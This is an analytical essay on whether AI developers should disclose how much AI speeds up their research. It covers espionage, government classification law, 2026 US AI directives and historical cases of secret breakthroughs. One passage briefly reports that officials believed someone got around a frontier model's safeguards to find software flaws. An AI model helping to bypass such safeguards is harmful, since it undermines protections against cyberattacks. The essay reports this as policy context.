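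In June 2026, President Trump directed US agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres against foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). OpenAI's staff found the recorder in the conference room about two days after someone planted it, so the company has some ability to detect spying. But a recorder is a crude device, and a major state can try many subtler methods at once. At the end of 2026, it is still safest to assume that such a state could steal important secrets from a developer if it made that a priority.

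If so, hiding the speedup does little good. A developer must control who can access its weights to protect them, and those controls work equally well whether or not the public knows how fast its research is going.

### What a spy learns from a published speedup

The leading developers are already obvious targets for espionage because they sell their models, publish test scores and raise money at enormous valuations. A speedup figure also compares a developer only with its own past, so a developer could double its pace and still be behind its competitors.

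Kokotajlo used to believe that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but he had changed his mind by 2025. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025) argued that China's government would probably find out what was happening anyway. Secrecy would then mainly keep the information from the American public, much as the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

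One reply is that a spy service still benefits from confirmation. Suppose a service can infiltrate only one of five developers and wants the one with the best research agent. It thinks there is a 40% chance that this is company A, and a 15% chance for each of the others. A trustworthy report that raised its confidence to 90% would more than double its chance of choosing correctly. But the report would hardly help if the service was already 85% sure, and wouldn't help at all if the service could infiltrate all five.

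Confirmation can also help an intelligence service decide when to act. A service that knows of a hidden flaw in a company's network may be able to use it only once before the company notices and fixes it, so it would want to wait until there is something especially valuable to take. A report that research has suddenly accelerated could be the signal. The service could also use a published figure to check whether an informant inside the company was telling the truth, or to persuade its own government to fund a bigger operation.

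These benefits are real but probably small for China, which has strong reasons to watch the leading American developers continuously. They could matter more for a state that has not yet decided whether to assign its best spies to AI.

Another reply is that a published figure tells smaller rivals, which have no intelligence services, what a great power would already know. But a company that can't find out who is ahead will usually also struggle to steal a well-guarded model, and is more likely to respond by investing in its own research. The exception is theft by an employee with access, who can give a start-up secrets it could never have obtained by hacking. Even then, the employee already knows how useful the company's tools are and hardly needs a public announcement.

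The espionage argument is therefore much stronger against publishing evidence and methods than against publishing the figure. A spy might learn from detailed evidence which team or project to target, even if the evidence doesn't show how anything works.

### The cost of compartments

Companies can limit what any one thief can take by dividing secret work into compartments, so that employees see only what they need. This can fail. If the charge against Alfozan is true, he used a recorder to get around this kind of restriction.

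Compartments also mean fewer people check the work. Kokotajlo expects that if a company built human-level AI in secret, only a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether it was safe. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. They would hesitate to consult outside experts for fear of leaks.

Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw that each reviewer has a 0.5% chance of noticing. Working independently, 30 reviewers have about a 14% chance of finding it, and 300 have about a 78% chance. But if each reviewer also has a 0.1% chance of leaking what they see, going from 30 reviewers to 300 raises the risk of a leak from about 3% to 26%. In practice, people at the same company tend to overlook the same things, so bringing in outsiders may help more than adding colleagues.

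Whether a 26% risk of a leak is acceptable depends on what could leak. A single leak of the model's weights could be a disaster, but a leak would do much less harm if reviewers had only the size of the speedup, some test results and the company's argument that its model is safe. A company can therefore let only a few people access its weights and still let many people examine its safety claims.

Kokotajlo makes a similar proposal, in which companies would publish their safety arguments and the capabilities of their internal models but keep the weights secret. They would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to every model they were still using internally. He thinks this would put ten to a thousand times as much brainpower on the safety problem, and would mostly give China's government information that it already had or could not use to go faster.

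Access on that scale would create a new opportunity for distillation, though, because some of the 10,000 researchers might pass the models' answers to a competitor. The campaigns that the US agencies described needed millions of requests, spread across many accounts to avoid detection. A company could make distillation harder by checking each researcher's identity and limiting their requests, although strict limits would also hinder honest safety research.

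## How a government could classify a company's AI progress

So far, the company has decided what to reveal. A government could take over that decision by classifying the information, which would legally restrict it to people with official clearance.

Suppose a private American developer that has never taken government money measures a speedup of 4 and wants to publish the figure. Federal officials who wanted to block publication could look to five areas of law, none of which was written for AI research.

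### Five routes in American law

Officials classify most American secrets under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. They may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. They must also be able to describe how disclosure would damage national security, and they may not classify anything to avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. The developer measured its speedup with its own staff and money, so officials cannot classify the figure under the order. If the developer told an agency in confidence, the agency could classify its own report on the subject, but the developer could probably still publish its own records.

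Nuclear weapons are an exception. Under the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954, information about how to design a nuclear weapon or make material for one is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, whoever creates it. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* explains that other information is open until an official acts to make it secret. The government has occasionally applied the nuclear rule to private work. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks government secrecy, a former classification official recalled that the rule covered some of the laser fusion technology that the company KMS Fusion developed in the early 1970s. The Acts might cover an AI model's description of a bomb, but not the pace of AI research.

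The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 can apply to any private invention, but only once someone files for a patent. If the head of an interested agency decides that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret (Federal Register, 2025). An inventor who disobeys can go to prison for up to two years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* counts 6,471 orders in force at the end of September 2024. *Your patent sucks*, a patent attorney's video from February 2026, puts the total at 6,543 and says that only 18 new orders in fiscal 2025 went to private inventors with no government ties. An AI developer can't patent a measured speedup in its research, because a measurement isn't an invention. It could patent the methods behind the speedup, but the Act doesn't apply if it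 keeps them as trade secrets instead.

Export controls restrict what a company may send abroad or share with foreigners at home. Giving controlled technology to a foreign employee in California counts as exporting it to that employee's country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without the usual public consultation. Officials might use such a letter to stop a company from showing its methods to a British evaluator, or even to some of its own foreign researchers. But the rules define technology as information needed to develop, make or use a controlled item, and a figure for how much AI speeds up research doesn't, by itself, help anyone do that. The rules also generally exempt published information, which makes them a poor tool for preventing publication.

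A contract can give the government more control because the company agrees to its terms. This developer has not signed one, but if it did research for the Pentagon, officials could classify the results as information produced for the government. The contract could also require security clearances for staff and give officials the right to review papers before publication.

The company could therefore legally publish its speedup of 4. To prevent this, Congress would probably have to pass an AI version of the Atomic Energy Act, and the courts would have to decide whether that law violated the constitutional right to free speech. They nearly decided the same question about the original Act in 1979.

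### The hydrogen bomb article

That year *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from unclassified sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. After the Department of Energy saw a draft, the government told a federal court that the article contained Restricted Data and asked for an order blocking publication.

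Judge Robert Warren granted one in March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He reasoned that wrongly letting the magazine publish could lead to nuclear war, which would be worse than wrongly taking away some of its freedom to publish.

Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought this case was different, partly because the Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed the government to ask for such an order.

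A researcher for the magazine's side then found detailed weapons reports on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. Officials had declassified them by mistake. Charles Hansen, a programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described much of the same design in a letter to a senator. A newspaper in Madison printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped its case the next day. *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue. *Born secret* notes that the courts dismissed the case as moot, so they never settled whether the government can permanently forbid private citizens to publish ideas they worked out themselves.

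Warren's argument about blind alleys would apply to an AI developer's methods and some of its evidence, but hardly to a speedup figure alone. Congress has also passed no equivalent law for AI, so the government's position would be closer to the one it had in the Pentagon Papers case, which it lost.

### The dispute over academic cryptography

Officials had even less legal basis when they tried to restrain cryptographers. In the mid-1970s, researchers at Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Until then, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had faced little competition from universities.

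In July 1977, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that publishing cryptography research might violate arms export rules. Meyer wrote as a private citizen, but Stanford's lawyers took the risk seriously. At a conference that October, Professor Martin Hellman presented two students' papers for them because the university thought it could defend a professor more easily than students.

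In 1978, the Patent Office issued secrecy orders to George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin who had designed a cipher device, and to a group in Seattle that had invented a voice scrambler. The inventors protested publicly, and the government withdrew both orders that year.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, turned to persuasion. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication and be free to ignore its advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers did send papers, and the agency objected to few of them.

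The government kept trying to use the law to restrict the publication of cryptography after voluntary review began. In January 1987, at the Army's request, the Patent Office issued a secrecy order on a method of proving one's identity that three Israeli scientists had already presented at conferences, but it soon withdrew the order. In 1999, a panel of federal appeals judges held that the government could not require a licence to publish encryption software. The full court set that opinion aside to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before it could.

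The cryptographers may have accepted review because it burdened them so little, but that light burden also meant review did little to stop the spread of cryptography. A frontier developer has more to lose than they did, both from cooperating, since the government would see the company's most valuable secrets, and from refusing, since the same government buys its products and can restrict its exports.

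### What the US government did in 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump set up a voluntary review of AI models in Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", which include finding and exploiting flaws in software. The director of the NSA decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

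Officials finished the detailed framework for these reviews by their August deadline but refused to publish it, although the order had classified only the benchmark and the threshold. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages with almost everything blacked out, as Marcus describes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

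According to leaked details reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. A company that never intended to release its best research agent might therefore never submit it for review, even if the agent had made the company's research four times as fast. The framework also limits employees' access to a model during the 30 days. If this limit applied to a model that a company was using for its own research, submitting the model would slow that research.

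Three days after the executive order, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which covers the government's own use of AI. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that suppliers need the government's approval to disable or substantially change any AI system the military depends on. With some exceptions, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. The memorandum offers willing companies help with security, such as vetting their staff, and orders standard methods for testing AI "at appropriate classification levels". The published text does not mention classifying a company's research progress, but it calls for a classified annex.

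Government testing was becoming less public too. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May and had renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A month later, Senator Ted Budd sent a letter (2026) to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. One of them was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Gizmodo, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, named as one of the officials who gave the order.

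The government owns the results of its own tests, so if the NSA measured how much a model speeds up AI research, it could classify the score. The company could still publish its own estimate, but outsiders would have no official number to check it against.

### The June export directive

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

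The dispute was about computer security. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said it had seen the technique used to find only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the same technique made a cyber weapon operable.

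Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) called the legal basis plausible and noted that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more doubtful. A customer who sends a question to a model never receives its weights or source code, and the Commerce Department's rules do not treat potential access to technology as an export.

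The directive did not stop Anthropic from announcing it that evening, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later. So the government had found a quick way to restrict a model, but not a way to keep a speedup secret. The directive could still have reduced the speedup by denying researchers access to the company's best model.

Officials also secured limits by asking for them. Protect Democracy reports that in late June, without any public order, OpenAI agreed to limit its next models to partners the government had vetted.

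Everything the government has published about these measures concerns cyber capability or its own use of AI, and none of it mentions research speedups. Yet Hendrix (2026) reports in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* that two days before the export directive, Dario Amodei had called for mandatory testing in four areas, including "automated R&D that could accelerate these other risks". The phrase "national security risks" is broad enough that officials could decide it includes automated research, and the public might not find out while the framework remains secret.

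### Chinese state secrets law

Chinese law sets fewer limits on what the government can classify. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, defines a state secret by its bearing on the country's security and interests, and it lists science and technology among the subjects covered. Officials can rank secrets at three levels, and both companies and state bodies must protect them. Information can be a state secret even if the state neither owns it nor paid for it, so a private Chinese developer with a speedup of 4 could not resist classification on those grounds, though an American one could.

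Little public evidence shows how China applies the law to AI companies. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they feared these people would reveal confidential information about the country's progress. Yet DeepSeek had published the training method for its R1 model that January, so officials were evidently not treating all frontier research as secret. If a Chinese developer says nothing about how much AI speeds up its research, foreigners can't tell whether it has no figure, prefers not to share one or is obeying a secret order.

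### What classification could protect

A company that invests in security pays the whole cost, but if a foreign state steals its research, the rest of the country shares the loss. Companies may therefore spend less on security than the public would want. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in Situational Awareness that unless security improved, AI labs in San Francisco and London would in effect be doing China's research for it.

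Classification could let the government require background checks and secure buildings, and prosecute people who leaked. The government could also impose secrecy on every developer at once, so none would lose recruits or investors to a more open competitor. Some test material probably should be secret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that attackers could use a detailed benchmark of hacking skill to improve their own systems.

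This is a good case for protecting weights and methods, but a much weaker one for hiding a speedup figure. But officials tend to classify too much of a project, because they can get into trouble for releasing something harmful and rarely do for withholding something harmless. Erwin Griswold, who argued the government's side in the Pentagon Papers case, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any sign that publication had harmed national security, and he thought classifiers worried more about embarrassment.

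The invention secrecy figures fit this pattern. From fiscal 2020 to 2024, the government imposed 674 new orders and rescinded 81, or about eight new orders for each one rescinded. Some of the inventions that remain secret may still be dangerous. But if officials treated a figure for AI research speedup the same way, it could stay secret for years after every rival had surpassed it.

Officials can classify only part of the information about a project, as the written rules for the Smyth Report showed in 1945. For AI, an agency might classify methods but leave the pace of progress unclassified.

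### Who would check the government's work

Classification also keeps evidence from people who might notice mistakes. METR found an error in Anthropic's staff survey because it could examine the company's evidence, and it was free to publish its objections. If the evidence had been classified, METR would have needed cleared staff to see it and official permission to write about it.

The NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. The paper proposes that independent research centres with government funding and secure facilities assess the standards, and that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners. Assessors with security clearances could find technical mistakes without revealing the benchmark.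 The public would still have to trust the assessors, but would no longer depend on a single agency's judgment.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, points out that the European Union's AI Office can also demand access to models, but under powers set out in a published law. RUSI warns that without shared standards, each American company has to negotiate with the government alone. A government could then reward companies that please it and punish ones that don't, and secrecy would make either hard to prove.

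### Hiding progress from one's own government

A company that expects classification has a reason to hide its speedup from the government as well as from the public. Foreigners usually can't get American security clearances, so classification could shut them out of the work. If a developer lost 40% of its researchers this way, and people's work and computing power count equally in the Cobb–Douglas formula, research on methods would fall to √0.6, or about 77%, of its previous speed. The developer might also lose the right to publish, to sell abroad or to choose its own partners.

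A company could avoid classification without lying by declining to measure how much AI speeds up its research, describing the speedup vaguely, or keeping its best research agent in-house so that nobody asks to review it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary system has gaps if major developers decline to take part. Developers may be wary of taking part because officials could ask probing questions about how they build and train their models.

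No public evidence shows that a developer has hidden its progress for this reason. Anthropic had more reason than most to fear the government after June, yet it let METR publish an estimate that its progress had doubled. Companies also have reasons to be open with officials. RUSI suggests that trusted partner status could help a company win government contracts and stay ahead of competitors. A developer might therefore confidentially tell the government about a large speedup while telling the public nothing. If it did the work under a classified contract, it could not legally say more.

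Officials could get more honest reports by promising that a large speedup would not by itself lead to restrictions, and by punishing false reports. But officials might then learn of a speedup so large that they wanted to act on it immediately. Developers who remember the 90-minute deadline would have reason to doubt the promise.

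## Historical breakthroughs kept secret and what followed

Governments and scientists have hidden important advances before, and several of those secrets are now old enough for historians to trace their effects. Five well-documented examples are the atomic bomb, the Soviet Union's first long-range missiles, public-key cryptography, stealth aircraft and Soviet biological weapons. In each case, it matters whom the secret was kept from, how long it lasted, how others found out, and what the secrecy changed.

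### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1945

Physicists acting on their own were the first to try to hide nuclear fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had feared since 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction could produce a bomb. In January 1939 he learned in New York that a neutron could split a uranium atom. A chain reaction might be possible if each split released more neutrons, and Szilard wanted to keep any such result from Nazi Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!", according to the historian Weart's *Scientists with a secret*.

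Szilard nearly succeeded anyway. Under his group's plan, physicists would send their papers to journals to establish who was first, the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. By early April, the Columbia physicists had asked their journal to hold their papers, and leading British physicists had promised support. The plan still needed the agreement of Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, which had already published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

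Joliot refused because he disliked secrecy on principle and his team needed to publish first to win funding for nuclear power research. The French also doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees. A mistaken American news report made them think the main result was already out. They also didn't believe that anyone could keep privately circulated copies out of Germany and the Soviet Union.

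On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began official research. Weart calls the failure of Szilard's plan disastrous, but it may have brought those programmes forward by only a few months, because the Columbia group had found the neutrons independently within weeks of the French.

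A second attempt worked. In June 1940, as France fell, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and within weeks his committee controlled everything published on the subject in the United States. By then Fermi had reluctantly agreed to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that a reactor could use ordinary graphite. German scientists made their own measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But withholding it helped only because the Germans had measured carbon incorrectly.

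In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant, looked through recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. From this he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Flerov was unusually well placed to notice, because two years earlier he and a colleague had reported in an American journal that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. The bookseller Ptak points out that this major discovery then dropped out of public view.

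Flerov could draw this conclusion because the Americans had been publishing and then stopped. An AI developer that stopped reporting its speedup after doing so every quarter would also reveal something, but one that had never reported anything would not.

Shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, Soviet intelligence learned that Britain and the United States were working on a fission weapon (Högselius and Klüppelberg, *Bomb Geographies*), so Stalin's government didn't depend on Flerov's reasoning. Soviet scientists already had the idea of a bomb, and in his 1941 *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, the physicist Maslov had urged the military to pursue atomic energy. But Soviet officials had assumed that nobody could build such a weapon in the foreseeable future. Learning that two rich countries thought otherwise persuaded them to take their own physicists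 seriously.

Spies later gave the Soviet Union the methods for building a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, knew as much as anyone about the design of the plutonium bomb, and the Los Alamos National Laboratory judges that his information was almost certainly the most useful the Soviets got from Los Alamos. Theodore Hall, who was 19 in 1944, passed on secrets even earlier. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved it a year or two.

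Most American politicians knew far less about the Manhattan Project than Soviet intelligence did. More than 100,000 people worked on it, and most members of Congress voted for its budget without knowing what it was for. As a senator, Harry Truman investigated the spending and asked the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, to explain it. According to the Nuclear Museum, Stimson told him only that it was classified, and Truman gave up. President Roosevelt had included an earlier vice president, Henry Wallace, in discussions of the project, but Truman knew no details as vice president in 1945. He became president on 12 April that year, almost four years after the first Soviet spy reports.

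General Groves and Stimson gave Truman his first full briefing on 25 April, with a 23-page memo and a 3-page one, in a meeting of at most 45 minutes. The historian Wellerstein argues in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that Truman never properly understood the plans. In July Truman wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one". Wellerstein believes that Truman realised Hiroshima was a city only after the bombing, and that he did not know a second bomb would follow so soon (AIP's *Q&A*, 2026). Wellerstein has found no evidence from the time that Truman saw the final order to strike, though most historians have assumed he did.

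On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. From then on, the military needed his express permission to use another bomb. If Wellerstein is right, the secrecy mattered a great deal, because Truman took control only once he understood what the weapon had done.

### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The Soviet Union hid how few long-range missiles it had. In 1957 it tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched the first satellite, Sputnik. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American analysts knew that the rocket worked, but they couldn't inspect the factories or launch sites to check how many had been built.

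Their estimates of the number of Soviet ICBMs ready to launch changed enormously over four years:

| Source of estimate | Mid-1961 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| National estimate, 1959 | 140 to 200 | – |
| National estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 | 75 to 125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |
| Later national estimate | – | 105 to 120 |

The US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961) put the Soviet long-range missile force at about a tenth of what analysts had predicted two years earlier. The Soviet government had decided to build only a few of its first, cumbersome ICBMs and wait for a better design. It had also deployed 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, mostly aimed at Europe, and the Americans had counted those about right.

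The bluff lasted about four years. In early 1960, a small group of American analysts looked for missile bases and found only one operational site, the test range at Tyuratam, but the official estimates stayed high. American satellites photographed much of the Soviet Union in the summer of 1961. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, also reported that the missile programme was in difficulty. Weapons and Warfare notes that officials lowered their estimates slowly because this evidence contradicted their expectations and they weren't yet sure they could trust Penkovsky. The Air Force, which would operate any new American ICBMs, was the slowest to lower its figures.

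In 1961 President Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, sped up American missile production. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs in silos and 41 submarines armed with nuclear missiles. The imaginary gap helped win support for this buildup but can't fully explain it, because the government set the final numbers after it knew that the gap did not exist. The boasting still hurt the Soviet Union. By March 1963 it was so far behind that American analysts expected it to look for other ways to offset this, according to the US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963).

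### Public-key cryptography

The British government's codebreaking agency, GCHQ, found the main ideas of public-key cryptography before the American academics who became famous for them. Its mathematicians had to keep their results within a small official circle. One of them, James Ellis, explains in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that most scientists want to publish first, but cryptography is worth most when adversaries know least about it.

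In January 1970 Ellis proved on paper that encryption without a shared key was possible if the recipient took part in the encryption, but he could not find a practical way to do it. GCHQ's mathematicians looked for one for three years, until Clifford Cocks, who had joined a few weeks earlier, thought of using prime numbers. A computer can easily multiply two large primes, but nobody knew a fast way to recover them from the product. Cocks said he needed no more than half an hour to work out the idea (Singh, 1999, *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*).

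Cocks wrote up the method in November 1973. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published nearly the same method in April 1977 and named it RSA after themselves. Malcolm Williamson, a colleague of Cocks, had devised another technique before Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published it in November 1976. The academics knew nothing of GCHQ's work.

The discoveries themselves stayed secret for only a few years, but GCHQ did not admit making them until December 1997. Its American counterpart, the NSA, knew of GCHQ's work by the early 1980s, and Diffie heard a rumour. He visited Ellis in 1982 and asked how he had invented public-key cryptography. Ellis would say only that "you people did much more with it than we did". GCHQ considered announcing its work in 1984, when the mathematics was already in textbooks. It dropped the idea when a retired intelligence officer's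 memoir, *Spycatcher*, embarrassed the government.

Britain gained little from the secret. Computers in the early 1970s were too slow for GCHQ to use the method. Williamson wanted to announce the work in 1976 to block Diffie and Hellman's patent application, but his managers overruled him. Twenty years later, the American company that sold RSA products was bought for $200 million. Singh thinks GCHQ might never have revealed the work on its own. If so, secure online commerce depended on outsiders making the same discovery.

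GCHQ's account rests mainly on papers that it chose to release. The security expert Schneier wrote in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that specialists accept it, and Diffie did too. A developer that hides a speedup and later wants credit for it would also have to persuade people with its own records.

### Stealth aircraft

In 1977 the Pentagon classified even the existence of its programme to build aircraft that radar could barely detect. It wanted to keep the Soviet Union from working on countermeasures, but it also hid the programme from nearly all members of Congress, and perhaps all of them, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Leaks of Classified National Defense Information* (1981).

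The secret was never very well kept. In June 1978 Benjamin Schemmer, the editor of the *Armed Forces Journal*, wrote a fairly detailed article from unclassified sources, but agreed not to print it when the Pentagon asked. As the programme's budget grew to perhaps 100 times its original size, more officials, contractors and members of Congress had to know about it. In August 1980 a magazine, a newspaper and a television network all reported on a stealth bomber. One member of the House committee complained that television viewers got clearer information on the evening of 20 August than the committee had received in a secret briefing that day.

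Two days later Defense Secretary Harold Brown confirmed that stealth technology existed and worked. His deputy for research, William Perry, listed what would stay secret: the techniques, how well each one worked, and the designs, budgets and schedules of particular aircraft. In the transcript, Air Force Magazine's *Pentagon News Conference* (1980), Brown also refused to name the contractors, because that would show outsiders where to look. Of the five cases, this one most resembles a developer publishing its speedup while withholding the evidence and methods.

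Brown had considered refusing to comment, but he thought reporters would take this as confirmation and compete to find out more. He had also considered trying to discredit the reports, but rejected this as wrong and impractical. He instead admitted that the programme existed, which let him tell everyone who worked on it exactly what they still had to protect.

The committee's investigators were not persuaded, and concluded that Brown had made the announcement to help President Carter's re-election campaign and that it had done serious damage. They argued that official confirmation was far more useful to Soviet planners than rumours, and gave them years to prepare before the bomber was ready. General Richard Ellis, who would have commanded the bombers, had warned that so much notice would "sound the death knell" of the system. The investigators could not establish whether the White House itself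 had planted the leaks.

Later events count against General Ellis's prediction. The first stealth fighter entered service in 1983, and the Pentagon kept it secret for another five years. In 1991 the aircraft flew over heavily defended Baghdad without a loss. Stealth was therefore still useful 11 years after the announcement, though this doesn't prove that the announcement did no harm, because Iraq's defences weren't the best that the Soviet Union could build.

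The Soviets also had part of the method all along, because Lockheed's engineers relied on equations that the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published openly in Moscow in 1962. The details weren't fully secure after 1980 either. NZPA-Reuter's *Pentagon holds back ‘stealth’ progress cash* reported that in 1986 Lockheed could not account for more than 1,400 classified documents at its stealth plant.

### Soviet biological weapons

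The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and other countries in signing a treaty that banned them. Britain's original draft had also banned research and provided for inspections, but the two superpowers removed both provisions. According to Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its programme just before the signing.

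The programme grew to include a large test site and between 40 and 50 other facilities, many of them disguised as civilian laboratories. By 1990 it had tested 13 agents and could have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Western governments suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

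The secret lasted until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the laboratories, defected to Britain. He showed that the programme was ten times as large as British and American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The treaty had given Western analysts a reason to expect little, and the Soviet government never boasted about these weapons as it had about its missiles.

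The programme did not end when the American and British governments learned of it. Between May 1990 and July 1991, their leaders and officials pressed the Soviet leadership as many as fifteen times to shut it down. Politburo records show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it, yet he repeatedly denied that it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but left the same military officials in charge. Talks about inspections collapsed in 1996. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders. Russia denies having any such programme today.

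American deception may have made matters worse. After 1969, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme. The White House found out in 1971 and stopped the deception. Leitenberg interviewed Soviet officials and concluded that the false story had not affected their decision to break the treaty. Soviet records never mention the story, so they neither support nor contradict his conclusion.

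### What the cases have in common

A rich rival sometimes learns a secret before the people who are supposed to oversee it. Stalin's government knew about the atomic project years before Truman did. Western leaders knew the extent of the Soviet biological programme more than two years before the Soviet and Russian public heard an official admission. But Congress, the public and, as far as anyone knows, the Soviet Union learned of the stealth programme at about the same time, mostly through the press. Neither Ellis nor Singh mentions a hostile state learning GCHQ's secret before the academics published.

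Rivals often overestimate what a secret programme has achieved. American intelligence agencies overestimated the Soviet missile force, and American physicists feared throughout the Second World War that Germany might get the bomb first, although Germany never built a working reactor. The same agencies later underestimated Soviet biological weapons. The difference seems to be that everyone could see Sputnik and Germany's expertise in nuclear physics, while the Soviets hid their biological programme behind a treaty and civilian laboratories. If this pattern holds, a developer that releases impressive models but refuses to discuss how much AI speeds up its research would invite higher guesses than one that releases nothing.

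A secret becomes less valuable once others rediscover it, and how quickly they do depends on what they need to repeat the work. A talented mathematician at GCHQ found a practical form of public-key cryptography in half an hour, and three academics later found it independently. Two laboratories detected the neutrons from fission within weeks of each other. Stealth aircraft required flight tests and years of engineering, and neither Russia nor China had its own stealth fighter in service until well into the 21st century. The methods behind a speedup in AI research are probably harder to repeat than public-key cryptography and easier than stealth, because many researchers might think of the same idea but few companies have enough chips to make it work.

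### The secrets that nobody knows about

All five secrets came out. Secrets that are still hidden can't appear on the list, so the known cases make secrets look harder to keep than they are.
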